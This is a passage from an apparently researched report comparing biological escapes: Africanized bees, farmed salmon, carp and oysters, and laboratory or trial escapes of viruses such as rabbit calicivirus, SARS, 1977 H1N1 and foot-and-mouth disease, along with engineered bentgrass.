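The most ambitious attempt was the Bee Regulated Zone, which the American and Mexican governments had set up by late 1987 at the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, the narrow part of southern Mexico. Workers set traps, destroyed colonies, restricted the movement of hives and released large numbers of European drones. Trapping projects at just two sites cost an estimated $6.3 million. According to EBSCO, the programme had "virtually no effect" on the bees' advance.

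The dates support that verdict. The bees entered Mexico at Tapachula and reached Hidalgo, about 1,400 kilometres away in a straight line, four years later. That is 350 kilometres a year, which is within their normal range of speeds. They had taken about as long to travel the 1,500 kilometres or more from Panama to Tapachula, with no such barrier in the way. The programme also started late. Tehuantepec is only about 350 kilometres from Tapachula, so at their usual speed the bees would have arrived there around the time the work began.

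The traps may, however, have held the bees back on the Pacific side. Geo-Mexico describes a map on which the bees advanced only along the Gulf coast in 1988 and 1989, before the front again stretched across the country in 1990. Mountains and dry country could have had the same effect. The bees still reached Texas along the Gulf coast, so holding them back on the Pacific side would have done little to delay their first arrival.

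A small, isolated group is a more realistic target. Californian officials reportedly removed one at Lost Hills in 1985, when the main front was still in Central America, so people must have carried those bees there. If the report is right, eradication can become possible again wherever a few colonies land far ahead of the rest. But Lost Hills lies at about 35.6° north, beyond the midpoint of the present ancestry gradient, so cold winters and interbreeding with the many local European bees might have eliminated the group anyway. Removing it also did not slow the bees coming overland, which later colonised southern California.

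Natural barriers have limited the spread in some places. Caron, an entomologist, listed Chile and a few Caribbean islands as the only exceptions to the bees' spread between Argentina and the south-western United States. On Catalina Island, off Los Angeles, bees have much less African ancestry than their latitude would suggest.

### Living with the bees

Brazilians had put their hives next to henhouses, pigsties and stables, and in the early years the new bees killed the animals. Many beekeepers gave up. The human death toll is uncertain. Kerr recalled that deaths rose from 120 a year to 180, whereas Time's count in the 1960s was ten in all. The authorities considered spraying insecticide over large areas, according to A.B.E.L.H.A.'s *Apiculture in Brazil*.

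The beekeepers who carried on moved their hives away from houses and livestock, and gave each hive its own stand so that opening one did not disturb the next. They wore full protective clothing, used bigger smokers to calm the bees, and bred from their gentler and more productive colonies. Scarpitta reports that Brazil's output of honey and wax rose by 35 per cent between 1956 and 1966, and that in 2022 the country was the world's seventh-largest honey exporter.

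Africanized bees probably explain some of the later growth in honey output, since they suit the climate and resist *Varroa*, a mite that devastates European colonies. But output in São Paulo had already more than doubled between 1920 and the early 1930s, when beekeepers there had only European bees. Better hives, and more of them, could also explain part of the later growth.

American beekeepers have mostly tried to keep their bees European by buying new queens every year. Schneider and colleagues say this can keep colonies manageable even where African bees live wild, as long as African drones account for no more than a quarter of matings. Beekeepers have to keep doing this because the offspring of a European queen and African drones can be as defensive as African bees. In 2004, Schneider and colleagues judged the economic damage to American farming to be less severe than first predicted.

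Africanized bees can also become less dangerous. Calfee and colleagues cite studies of a population in Puerto Rico that evolved weaker nest defence while keeping its African ancestry and other African traits. Their own results suggest that aggression may not explain the invasion's success. Earlier breeding experiments had linked three main regions of the genome to defensive behaviour, and none overlapped the regions where natural selection had favoured African or European DNA. *Seasonal variation in defense behavior in European and scutellata-hybrid honey bees* found no link between African ancestry and defensiveness in San Diego colonies.

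Puerto Rico may be a special case, because the sea limits how many of the mainland's more defensive bees arrive. Even so, its Africanized bees are as hard to remove as those elsewhere, but much less dangerous to live near.

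## Why did some farmed species establish in the wild while others failed?

Farms have lost hundreds of thousands of Atlantic salmon on coasts where the species is not native, but no lasting sea-run population seems to have resulted. Silver carp, bighead carp and Pacific oysters spread from farms and are now permanently established over large areas. The best explanation is whether the species could complete its life cycle in the new place. More releases probably helped a species establish sooner where it could do this, but they made almost no difference elsewhere.

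### A century of failed salmon

Atlantic salmon hatch in rivers, feed at sea and return to a river to spawn. Between 1905 and 1934 the government of British Columbia released 7.5 million young Atlantic salmon, mostly on the east coast of Vancouver Island and in the lower Fraser River. Some may have bred in the Cowichan River, but no population lasted. Washington's fisheries department released about 76,000 smolts, young salmon ready to go to sea, between 1951 and 1981, but all of those attempts failed too, according to a state briefing by Warheit (2017). People tried at least 170 times to introduce the species in 34 American states outside its native range, and none of those attempts founded a population.

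These failures imply that p, the chance that one released animal founds a lasting population, is very low. If each of British Columbia's 7.5 million fish had had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that all of them would fail was about 1 in 1,800. Their chances weren't independent, because a bad year at sea can kill a whole batch, but the releases continued for three decades, so one bad year can't explain all the failures.

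Escapes from salmon farms then added larger fish, which should have a better chance of surviving to spawn. Warheit lists escapes in Washington of 107,000 salmon in 1996, 369,000 in 1997 and 115,000 in 1999. Biologists in British Columbia have found young salmon that were apparently the offspring of escapees, so some escapees can spawn, but they have not sustained a population.

A small population of Atlantic salmon could have gone unnoticed in some rivers, but probably not in all of them. Young farmed salmon had been escaping into Washington's Chehalis River since the mid-1980s, and tribal fishers there catch about a tenth of the adult fish that swim upstream. If 20 Atlantic salmon had returned in a given year, the fishers would have had an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. By 1998 they had caught no Atlantic salmon.

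### The collapse at Cypress Island

On 19 August 2017, a net pen holding about 305,000 Atlantic salmon broke up off Cypress Island, Washington. Its owner, Cooke Aquaculture, first estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 fish had escaped, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *WDFW encourages anglers to fish for escaped Atlantic salmon* (2017). State investigators later put the number at up to 263,000, The Narwhal reported. The investigators blamed the collapse on 110 tons of mussels and other growth that the company had failed to clean off its nets, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *State investigation finds Cooke’s negligence was primary cause* (2018).

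Within three days the state was urging anglers to catch as many of the escaped salmon as they could, and tribal fishers caught 55,000 in the following weeks, about a fifth of the total. By October the fish were too scattered for the boats to keep chasing them. KUOW's *Atlantic salmon swim far and wide after fish farm collapse* (2017) reports catches in five Washington rivers and in British Columbia's Harrison River, although the Harrison fish may have come from a Canadian farm.

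Perhaps 200,000 salmon were still at large after the main recapture effort, and some had entered rivers as if to spawn. Nobody appears to have found a breeding population since. Many no doubt starved, were eaten by predators or were caught by anglers, but the result also fits the species' long record of failing to establish in the region. The company paid a penalty of $332,000, about $1.30 per escaped fish, and the legislature voted to phase out the farming of non-native fish, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Cooke Aquaculture will pay full $332,000 penalty for fish pen collapse* (2019).

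### Why other salmon and trout succeeded

Crude hatchery methods can't explain the early failures, because the same methods established brown, brook and rainbow trout across much of North America, often at the first attempt. Abundant Pacific salmon probably didn't keep newcomers out either, since those trout became established during the same period.

The number of fish released doesn't fully explain which salmon established in the Great Lakes. It might explain why chinook, a Pacific species, did better than Atlantic salmon, since hatcheries released 336 million chinook and only 4 million Atlantic salmon between 1966 and 1998. But pink salmon, another Pacific species, established from a single batch of about 21,000 young fish that a hatchery discarded in 1956.

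The sea may be the main obstacle for Atlantic salmon. Some spend their whole lives in fresh water, and these appear to have established in Argentina and New Zealand. A sea-run fish in a new ocean has to find food and then return to a river at the same time as other spawners, and Atlantic salmon may inherit migratory behavior that doesn't work elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Weaker competition could also be part of the reason, since the lakes in Argentina and New Zealand had no native salmon or trout.

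Southern South America offers the closest comparison. Brown and rainbow trout established there after people stocked rivers with them in the early twentieth century. In the late 1970s and 1980s, companies released batches of young chinook salmon in southern Chile for ocean ranching, in which salmon feed at sea and return to the release site for harvest. Some swam up other rivers instead, and within about two decades biologists found wild runs. Chinook now breed in rivers in both Chile and Argentina.

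Atlantic salmon farms on the same coast have lost far more fish, including nearly 700,000 in one accident in 2018, apparently without founding a sea-run population. Both species had cold, clean rivers to spawn in and no native salmon to compete with, so release numbers can't explain why only the chinook established. But Withler (1982), in *Transplanting Pacific Salmon*, reviewed a century of attempts to move chinook and other Pacific salmon outside their native range and found that the fish survived only occasionally.

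Whether a species establishes can also depend on which population people release. From the 1950s, Soviet hatcheries released pink salmon in north-west Russia, mostly from eggs collected on the Pacific island of Sakhalin, and the runs kept dying out. A 1985 shipment from a colder river further north founded a lasting population. Its descendants have established in Norwegian rivers, with heavy runs in odd-numbered years since 2017, according to Veterinærinstituttet's *Skader på stedegen fisk i vassdrag med tiltak mot pukkellaks* (2026). A long record of failure is therefore better evidence about the stocks people have tried than about the species.

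### Carp in the Mississippi

Fish farmers brought silver and bighead carp from Asia to Arkansas in the early 1970s. Both species filter plankton, so farmers and public agencies used them to clean fish ponds and sewage lagoons. By the late 1970s, several state, federal and private sites held silver carp. The fish had appeared in open rivers by the early 1980s, and from about the end of that decade biologists found young that had hatched in the wild. Their numbers grew enormously after 2000.

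Agencies distributed carp and put them in places from which they could easily escape. Floods, which people often blame for the escapes, probably did wash many out of farm ponds. Nobody knows how many carp escaped or on how many occasions.

The Mississippi suited the carp well. They spawn in flowing water, and their eggs must drift for a day or more before hatching, so the fish need a long stretch of river without a dam or still water. The Mississippi and its large tributaries have many such stretches, plenty of plankton, and quiet backwaters for the young. A large female can also release more than a million eggs.

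The carp in the Mississippi had both repeated releases and an excellent habitat, so their success there can't show which mattered more. Their record elsewhere helps separate the two. People in many countries have to keep restocking silver carp in lakes and reservoirs where the fish grow well but can't breed for lack of a suitable river. This looks much like the Atlantic salmon's failure in the Pacific, except that biologists know which part of the carp's life cycle fails.

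### Oysters in water thought too cold

Dutch growers began importing Pacific oysters in 1964, after the severe winter of 1962–63 had killed many of their native ones. They expected them to grow but not breed, because the larvae drift for two weeks or more and need warm water. But wild young oysters appeared in the mid-1970s. On the German island of Sylt, where farming started in 1986, people found the first wild oysters in 1991. The species now forms reefs along much of the North Sea coast.

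The forecast was probably right about an average summer, but the oysters only needed an unusually warm one. Adults survive most northern winters and live for many years, and a female can release tens of millions of eggs in a season. If one summer in ten is warm enough for larvae to settle, the chance of at least one such summer is 69 per cent over 11 years and 96 per cent over 30. Rising sea temperatures then made warm summers more common. By contrast, the British clawed frogs coped with ordinary years until a rare harsh winter killed them.

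| Farmed species | How it got out | Scale of release | Fit with the new place | Time until people recognised wild breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic salmon, Pacific coast of North America | Stocking, then farm escapes | Millions of young fish, then hundreds of thousands of larger ones | Good rivers, but the life cycle fails | Some breeding, but no lasting population |
| Chinook salmon, southern South America | Ocean ranching | Repeated batches | Good rivers and sea feeding | About two decades or less |
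| Silver and bighead carp, Mississippi | Farm escapes and stocking | Unknown, at many sites | Very good | 15 to 20 years |
| Pacific oyster, Netherlands | Spawning on farm plots | Continuous | Good in warm summers | About 11 years |

The oyster is the best evidence that repeated release helps a species establish, because farms kept adults in the sea until a suitable summer came. The usual idea of an escape hardly applies to oysters, because larvae drift out with the tide even if every adult stays on the farm.

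### Farmed genes in wild salmon

In the North Atlantic, escaped farmed salmon can do lasting harm without founding a population, because they breed with wild salmon. Their genes can then persist in the wild population, which biologists call introgression. As with the Africanized bee, compatible mates remove much of the Allee effect. Atlantic salmon that escape on the Pacific coast have no such mates. In most laboratory crosses between Atlantic and Pacific species, almost no eggs survived to hatch. In the best large trial, with steelhead trout, about 6 per cent did, and steelhead spawn in a different season from Atlantic salmon.

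Farmed salmon differ from wild ones after 14 generations of breeding for traits such as fast growth. Hagen, Hindar and colleagues (2025) report in *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon* that the offspring of farmed and wild salmon survive less well than purely wild fish, and that competition from these young fish can also reduce the survival of wild ones.

Natural selection removes some of the farmed ancestry that escaped salmon introduce into wild populations. Wacker, Aronsen and colleagues (2021), in *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon*, followed two groups of young salmon in a northern Norwegian river from the year they hatched to the age of two. The level of farmed ancestry fell by 64 per cent in one group and 37 per cent in the other.

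A simple model shows why the mixing can persist anyway. Suppose escapees add m percentage points of farmed ancestry each generation and selection removes a fraction s of what is there. Farmed ancestry settles at m/s, where the two balance. If m is 2 points and s is a half, that level is 4 per cent, and doubling the escapes doubles it. The number of escapees therefore matters a great deal here, although it made almost no difference to the same species in the Pacific.

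In the model, farmed ancestry would halve every generation, or about every five years, if escapes stopped, so it would fall from 4 per cent to 1 per cent in a decade. Real populations would probably recover more slowly. As farmed and wild genes mix, the harmless farmed genes become separated from the harmful ones, and selection no longer removes the harmless ones. Selection also works by killing young fish, and a small population can't easily sustain those losses.

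Farmed salmon genes persist in a different way from carp. Netting can't remove the genes from a river, because most of the fish that carry them are otherwise wild salmon. The genetic mixing might fade over several generations, but only if fewer farmed salmon escape.

### How Norway measures the mixing

Norway, the world's largest producer of farmed Atlantic salmon, monitors escaped fish and their genes. Fieldworkers count escapees by snorkelling down rivers. They also examine the scales of captured fish, because the scales' growth rings differ between farmed and wild salmon. The programme covered 140 rivers in 2014, 218 in 2020 and 165 in 2024, according to *Rømt oppdrettslaks* (Moberg, 2025), a talk by an adviser at Norway's Directorate of Fisheries.

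The genetic test is harder because Norwegian farmed salmon descend from Norwegian wild ones. Geneticists look for single positions in the DNA where one variant is consistently more common in farmed fish. They then compare each salmon with simulated farmed and wild populations and estimate the probability that it belongs to the wild one.

The routine test uses 48 markers. Hagen and colleagues chose up to 250 new ones for each of Norway's two main genetic groups of wild salmon. Geneticists measure the difference between two populations on a scale called F_ST, which runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete difference). The new markers raised the measured difference between farmed and wild fish from 0.055 to 0.094 in the Atlantic group and from 0.132 to 0.322 in the northern group. A larger difference makes it easier to recognise mixed ancestry in an individual fish.

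Hagen and colleagues put the share of populations with farmed ancestry at about two-thirds of the 250 that geneticists have studied, which hold more than 90 per cent of Norway's wild salmon. Diserud (2023), in *Genetisk påvirkning fra rømt oppdrettslaks på ville laksebestander*, gives a more detailed breakdown for 239 populations:

| Genetic change from farmed salmon | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
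| None observed | 80 | 33% |
| Weak change indicated | 69 | 29% |
| Moderate change found | 22 | 9% |
| Large change found | 68 | 28% |

The two-thirds figure therefore includes many populations with only weak signs of mixing. Counting only populations with moderate or large changes still gives 38 per cent.

In Ireland, geneticists sampled 6,322 young salmon from 133 rivers between 2023 and 2025 and found farmed ancestry in 34 per cent of wild populations, according to Oceanographic's *One third of wild Irish Atlantic salmon carry farmed fish genetics* (2026).

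### How many salmon escape now?

Nobody knows how many farmed salmon escape, even in Norway, where farmers must report any escape they suspect. By 11 December 2025 they had reported 1,007 escaped salmon for the year, a figure Moberg called obviously wrong. It left out a single escape of 27,800 fish, averaging 5.5 kilograms, from a farm in Troms that February. DNV (2026), which monitored the aftermath, reports that just over 1,200 of them, about 4 per cent, were recaptured at sea. The directorate ordered the company to monitor 20 rivers.

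Some of the errors are innocent, because counters on the boats that move live fish are inaccurate and farms often don't know exactly how many fish they started with. Others benefit the farm, such as reporting only the fish it recaptured or blaming predators for missing fish. The directorate has proposed that farms should always know their stock to within 1 per cent, but an escape of 2,000 fish from a pen of 200,000 could still go unnoticed.

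The rise in reports of suspected escapes probably doesn't mean that more fish are escaping. Heen (2026), in *Rømmingsåret 2025*, counts 125 reports in 2023, 160 in 2024 and 223 in 2025, and attributes the increase to greater awareness of the duty to report. Most of the latest increase came from companies that service the farms, whose reports rose from 13 to 63. Farmers made the other 160 reports in 2025. They had confirmed 39 of these as escapes, and 37 were still unresolved, according to *Årsrapport 2025* from the Norwegian fisheries directorate (Fiskeridirektoratet). The directorate considers the reported numbers unfit for judging whether the industry is sustainable.

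*Identifying escaped farmed salmon from fish scales using deep learning* estimates the true number of escapes from Norwegian farms at 200,000 to 300,000 a year. Those farms hold about 450 million salmon, so if the estimate is right, they contain more than 99.9 per cent of their fish each year. The escapees are still a serious problem because farmed salmon outnumber wild ones roughly a thousand to one.

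Counts in rivers are more reliable, and they are encouraging. Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute, reported in 2025 that the share of escaped fish was still falling. It also reports that a trap on the river Etne caught 1,409 wild salmon and only 16 escapees that year. The industry body Sjømat Norge's *Rekordlavt innslag av rømt fisk* reports that the share of escapees among spawning fish is the lowest since its programme for removing them began ten years ago, with removal in 49 selected rivers.

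A low average can hide a bad local year. In rivers around Trondheim Fjord, farmed fish made up at most 1.6 per cent of anglers' catches each year from 2012 to 2023. In 2024 the share rose to 10.2 per cent.

An estimated three million farmed salmon have escaped in Scotland in 30 years. Scotland now has a voluntary scheme in which farms pay up to £50,000, with larger payments when more fish escape. Baynes (2026) found in *New salmon farmers scheme condemned as “greenwashing opportunity”* that the industry controls the scheme. Such payments give farms a reason to report fewer escapes unless someone else counts the fish.

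### Sterile fish and closed pens

Farmers can make salmon sterile by putting newly fertilised eggs under high pressure, which makes the eggs keep a third set of chromosomes. The resulting triploid females normally produce no usable eggs. Triploid males may still court wild females and cause them to waste their eggs, so farmers who use the method prefer all-female stock.

The treatment usually works on more than 98 per cent of eggs, but a small failure rate leaves many fertile fish in a large escape. At a 99 per cent success rate, the 263,000 salmon from Cypress Island would have included about 2,600 fertile ones. Testing a sample can't rule out fertile fish. American inspectors check 120 fish from each batch of triploid grass carp, which people stock to eat waterweed. If all 120 pass, as many as 2.5 per cent of the batch could still be fertile, at 95 per cent confidence. The real rate is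 probably much lower, because producers test the fish individually first.

Sterility is more useful against genetic mixing than against a new invasion. In Norway, making 99 per cent of escaped salmon sterile would cut the flow of farmed genes into wild salmon by about 99 per cent. But suppose 100,000 carp escaped into a river that suited them, 99 per cent of them were sterile, and each fertile one had a 0.5 per cent chance of founding a population. The 1,000 fertile fish would still have about a 99 per cent chance of founding one. Sterile (triploid) salmon tend to have more deformities and cope less well with warm water, which has discouraged farmers from using them.

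Physical barriers have a better measured record, at least on land. Surveyors searched rivers near 32 land-based hatcheries in western Norway in 2024 and 2025 and found confirmed escapees near one hatchery. Similar surveys had found them at 6 of 25 sites in 2015 and 3 of 18 in 2017. Norway's fisheries directorate, Fiskeridirektoratet, thinks technical rules introduced in 2018 may explain the improvement. The fall from 21 per cent of sites in the two earlier surveys combined to 3 per cent is unlikely to be chance alone, though the sites may have differed, and a survey can miss fish. Inspectors still found an average of 5.6 rule breaches per visit to land-based sites.

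Most hatcheries keep salmon only while they are small, and the fish then move to open pens at sea. Floating pens with solid walls could reduce escapes at that stage because they keep out most salmon lice, a parasite, so the fish need less delousing, one of the operations during which they escape. But too few of these pens are in commercial use to estimate their failure rate reliably. Heen notes that technical faults caused several of the largest escapes, and solid walls can fail just as nets can.

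## How did escaped viruses and engineered organisms compare with escaped animals?

Escaped viruses were usually either eliminated or permanently established within weeks or months, whereas the frogs and bees took years or decades to reach either outcome. Officials ended several laboratory escapes of SARS, and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in England, within about two months of recognising them. A rabbit virus in Australia could no longer be contained about six weeks after it left its enclosures, even though people noticed that escape sooner than the others. The outcome seems to have depended mostly on whether officials could reach nearly all the infected hosts. Engineered plants and fish behaved much more like ordinary escaped organisms than like viruses.

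### How contagion differs from population growth

An escaped frog has to find food and a mate, and its young take months to mature, whereas a virus copies itself inside its host, and the host can infect others within days. The virus also doesn't need anyone to run it, as a leaked file does.

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, R, the average number of hosts each infected host infects. If R is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to 64 new cases in the sixth round, a month later, and 4,096 in the twelfth. Travellers and insects can also carry a virus much further than a frog can move on its own.

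Contagion is easier to stop in one respect, because most infections end within weeks, when the host recovers or dies, while an adult clawed frog can go on breeding for years. An outbreak therefore dies out if each case keeps causing fewer than one new infection on average, even if officials never find every case. If each case would otherwise cause R new infections, officials have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of them, which means more than half when R is 2 and more than two-thirds when R is 3.

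Some outbreaks also end by chance. In a simple model where some cases infect many people and others infect none, if R is above 1, a chain that starts with one case dies out by itself with probability 1/R. If R is 2, a single escape dies out half the time. Repeated escapes raise the risk just as repeated releases of animals do, with p in the earlier formula equal to 1 − 1/R.

### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

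Rabbit haemorrhagic disease kills most of the adult European rabbits that catch it. Australia has long regarded its wild rabbits as a serious pest, so in 1991 scientists imported the calicivirus that causes the disease into a secure laboratory. In March 1995 they began trials on Wardang Island, about 4 kilometres off the coast of South Australia. Cooke and Fenner (2002) report in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* that staff kept the rabbits behind several fences, treated burrows with insecticide, trapped flies and cleared all rabbits from a 300-metre-wide strip around the site.

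The trials made the virus look less contagious than it was. Fourteen deliberately infected rabbits led to only 13 further infections, an average of less than one each. But staff removed every carcass within a day and killed many of the insects, which suppressed the route of spread that later proved most important.

In late September 1995 the virus spread between enclosures. Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* that the first rabbit outside the quarantine area caught it on 24 September. Staff found a dead rabbit there on 29 September and began poisoning rabbits and destroying burrows. On 12 October an infected rabbit turned up on the mainland at Point Pearce, where the virus had probably arrived about 11 days earlier. The state then started Operation Garter, its prepared plan to kill rabbits around any mainland outbreak.

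By the end of October, people had found infected rabbits at two places more than 300 kilometres from the island. Early in November, officials accepted that the virus would remain in Australia permanently and stopped trying to contain it.

Operation Garter probably could not have succeeded, however well the teams at Point Pearce worked. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) reports that virus from Yunta, one of the distant sites, was genetically identical to virus from Wardang Island but slightly different from the Point Pearce virus. The simplest explanation is that the virus travelled directly from the island to Yunta. Winds on 12 to 14 October could have carried insects with the virus to Yunta, so it may have arrived there just as people found the first infected rabbit on the mainland.

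The evidence that flies spread the virus is circumstantial but strong. Blowflies trapped just outside the quarantine area on 24 September tested positive for the virus, and laboratory work later showed that flies can carry enough of it to infect a rabbit. By November the disease had also reached Spilsby Island, an uninhabited island about 20 kilometres offshore.

Schwensow and colleagues calculate that the virus spread through Australia at 2 to 9 kilometres a day in its first three months. The clawed frogs in western France take nearly two years to advance 2 kilometres. Cooke and Fenner report that the virus moved through south-eastern Spain at only about 15 kilometres a month, or half a kilometre a day, so insects or weather probably helped it spread faster in Australia.

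The same virus reached Mexico in 1988 in a shipment of rabbit meat from China, and the authorities eradicated it. Cooke and Fenner attribute the eradication to the absence of wild European rabbits in Mexico. All the rabbits that could catch the disease had owners, so officials could find them.

### Deliberate spread after the escape

The virus reached every mainland state and territory of Australia within eight months, according to Time's *Warren Peace*. People unofficially carried it to some of these places. Official releases began only in October 1996, after governments assessed the virus's safety and asked for public comments. *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998) lists results for 785 release sites, with obvious disease at 377, none at 192 and no information for the other 216.

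These official releases probably did little to make the virus permanent, since it was already well established at many of the release sites. They may have filled some gaps in its range, and they ended any remaining interest in removing it. Schwensow and colleagues say rabbit numbers fell by 60 per cent nationally. The effect was weaker in cooler, wetter areas, partly because a harmless related virus there gave rabbits some immunity.

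Clearing the virus from one district would achieve little. Schwensow and colleagues compared virus samples from rabbits that died at one South Australian site between 1999 and 2011. Each outbreak's virus was seldom closely related to the previous year's, so the virus had apparently died out locally and returned from elsewhere once there were enough young rabbits to infect.

Deliberate spread mattered more in New Zealand. The government decided against using the virus in July 1997, but by late August it was on at least one farm in Central Otago. Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, reports that a farmer allegedly smuggled it in from Australia. Officials tried to contain it, then discovered that farmers were spreading it on bait. The government legalized the practice in September.

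In a natural outbreak in Central Otago, the virus advanced only about 6 kilometres a month, so containment might have had a chance if the farmers had wanted it to work. They preferred to keep the virus even though the authorities wanted to remove it, just as Brazilian beekeepers had preferred to keep the African queens they received.

### Where did the 1977 influenza come from?

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957, when a different influenza virus replaced it. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union later that year and spread around the world. The illness was mostly mild and largely confined to people under 25, most of whom had never been exposed to H1N1. The virus's genes almost matched those of strains from about 1950.

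Storage in a freezer is by far the best explanation for the virus's missing mutations. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, so more than two decades of unnoticed infections in people should have produced many changes. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* also considers whether the virus could have lain dormant in a person, but notes that nobody has found a dormant phase in influenza. Another idea was that it had survived in nature, and in 2006 researchers reported finding a similar virus in Siberian lakes. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) says that later work traced the lake virus to a laboratory too.

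It is less clear how the virus got from the freezer into people. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or researchers may have tested a live vaccine they had not weakened enough. Someone could also have released it as a weapon, though a mild strain to which older people were largely immune would have been an odd choice.

The vaccine explanation has some support. Many samples of the virus were unusually sensitive to temperature, a property that vaccine researchers sought in weakened strains. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) points out that an outbreak of swine H1N1 at an American army base in early 1976 led the United States to launch a national vaccination programme that March. This also gave laboratories elsewhere a reason to thaw their old H1N1 strains.

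In Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*, Burke cites genetic dating that puts the first human infections in April or May 1976. If that estimate is right, a foreign laboratory had only a few months after the army outbreak to prepare and test a vaccine.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a new study had found signs of laboratory evolution in the virus's genes. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, took this as further evidence of a failed vaccine. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, was more cautious because scientists' samples usually capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

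Signs of laboratory growth don't show whether the virus came from an accident or a vaccine trial, because a trial would also have used a virus from a laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they state as fact that the release was accidental. Kalyar (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, more reasonably finds a high probability of an unnatural origin without calling it definitive. If there was a trial, people were given the virus on purpose, so the outbreak didn't begin with an escape.

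Whatever its origin, the virus had probably been spreading for about a year before anyone identified it. Nobody could tell its mild cases from other influenza by symptoms, so contact tracing was hopeless. It circulated alongside another influenza virus for about three decades, until a new H1N1 strain displaced it after 2009.

### Why the SARS escapes ended

SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 before the World Health Organization declared the outbreak over in July 2003. During the next ten months, six people caught it in laboratories. One was in Singapore, one in Taipei and four at a single institute in Beijing.

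The student in Singapore had been working on a different virus, but SARS had contaminated the samples. Dhawan and colleagues count 84 contacts, none of whom fell ill. The researcher in Taipei had cleaned up a spill carelessly and then flown to a conference. Officials quarantined 74 or 95 contacts, depending on the report, and found no further cases.

The virus spread further in Beijing. A student travelled home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the spread stopped. The six laboratory infections led to seven others. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* gives the same total. The 13 cases caused an average of about half an infection each.

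Quarantine doesn't fully explain why the escaped SARS virus died out. Five of the six people infected in laboratories passed it to nobody. Two of them fell ill in Beijing in February 2004, but officials didn't confirm their infections until May, so prompt contact tracing can't be why the virus didn't spread from them.

SARS was still well suited to containment. Few people had it without symptoms, and most became ill enough to go to hospital, where staff could isolate them and list whom they had met. When the laboratory cases appeared, officials also already knew how to trace and quarantine people, because they had just done so during the main outbreak in 2003. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) describes early detection and thorough follow-up of contacts as the critical factor in ending that outbreak in Singapore.

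### Foot-and-mouth disease near Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease causes blisters in cattle, sheep and pigs. On 3 August 2007, vets sampled sick cattle on a farm in Surrey, 4.4 kilometres from the Pirbright site, where two laboratories handled the virus. *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2008) reports that within 24 hours geneticists had matched the virus in the samples to a 1967 strain that both laboratories used. Investigators later found that a damaged drain had leaked the virus into the ground, and that vehicles had probably carried contaminated mud past farms. Dhawan and colleagues date the escape to between 13 and 26 July, so detection took one to three weeks.

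Officials killed the animals on the affected farms, restricted the movement of livestock and searched for infection within 10 kilometres. They found no more cases and lifted the restrictions too early. On 12 September they confirmed a new case outside the search area.

The virus from the new farm differed from the first farm's by nine mutations. In part of an earlier British outbreak, the virus had differed by an average of 4.5 mutations from one infected farm to the next, so Cottam and colleagues predicted that searchers had missed at least one farm in between. Tests on sheep then led the searchers to a farm where the disease had gone unnoticed for two to five weeks. Searchers found the last of the eight infected premises at the end of September. By then, officials had killed 1,578 animals.

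The response worked despite that serious mistake. Cattle live behind fences and have owners, who must report signs of the disease, and the government already had the power to slaughter the animals. Officials in South Australia also had a plan, but they had no list of wild rabbits and no way to stop the flies.

| Escape | Time before recognition | Hosts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Weeks for the case that spread | People, mostly ill enough for hospital | Ended after seven further infections |
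| Foot-and-mouth, Surrey, 2007 | One to three weeks | Farm animals | Ended in about two months |
| Rabbit virus, South Australia, 1995 | 5 days on the island, 11 on the mainland | Wild rabbits, with flies as carriers | Permanent |
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | About a year | People, mostly with mild illness | Spread worldwide and never contained |

### Engineered grass and fluorescent fish

Creeping bentgrass is a perennial grass used on golf courses. Developers engineered a variety to survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller, so that greenkeepers could spray weeds without harming the turf. Growers planted fields of it for seed in Oregon in 2002 and removed them after the 2003 harvest.

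The removal came too late to recover all the resistant plants. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* tested seed collected each year from non-resistant grasses in the area by spraying the seedlings with glyphosate. Any survivors must have inherited resistance through pollen. In 2003, 58 of 15,963 seedlings survived (0.36 per cent), and in 2006, 6 of 104,832 did (0.006 per cent). The mix of grasses varied between years, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But resistant plants were evidently still flowering three years after the fields had gone, and their pollen had also carried the gene into redtop, a related grass.

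The plant's ordinary biology explains most of this. Bentgrass lives for years, scatters tiny seeds and releases pollen into the wind, and unmodified bentgrass already grew wild nearby. As with farmed salmon, the escaped plants could pass their genes to compatible relatives.

Glyphosate resistance helps the grass mainly where people spray. In *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds*, researchers mimicked the trait in ordinary plants because using engineered ones would have risked another escape. These plants produced more shoots and flowers in sprayed plots, most likely because the spray had killed their neighbours. Resistance also makes the grass harder to remove, because managers can no longer kill it with glyphosate.

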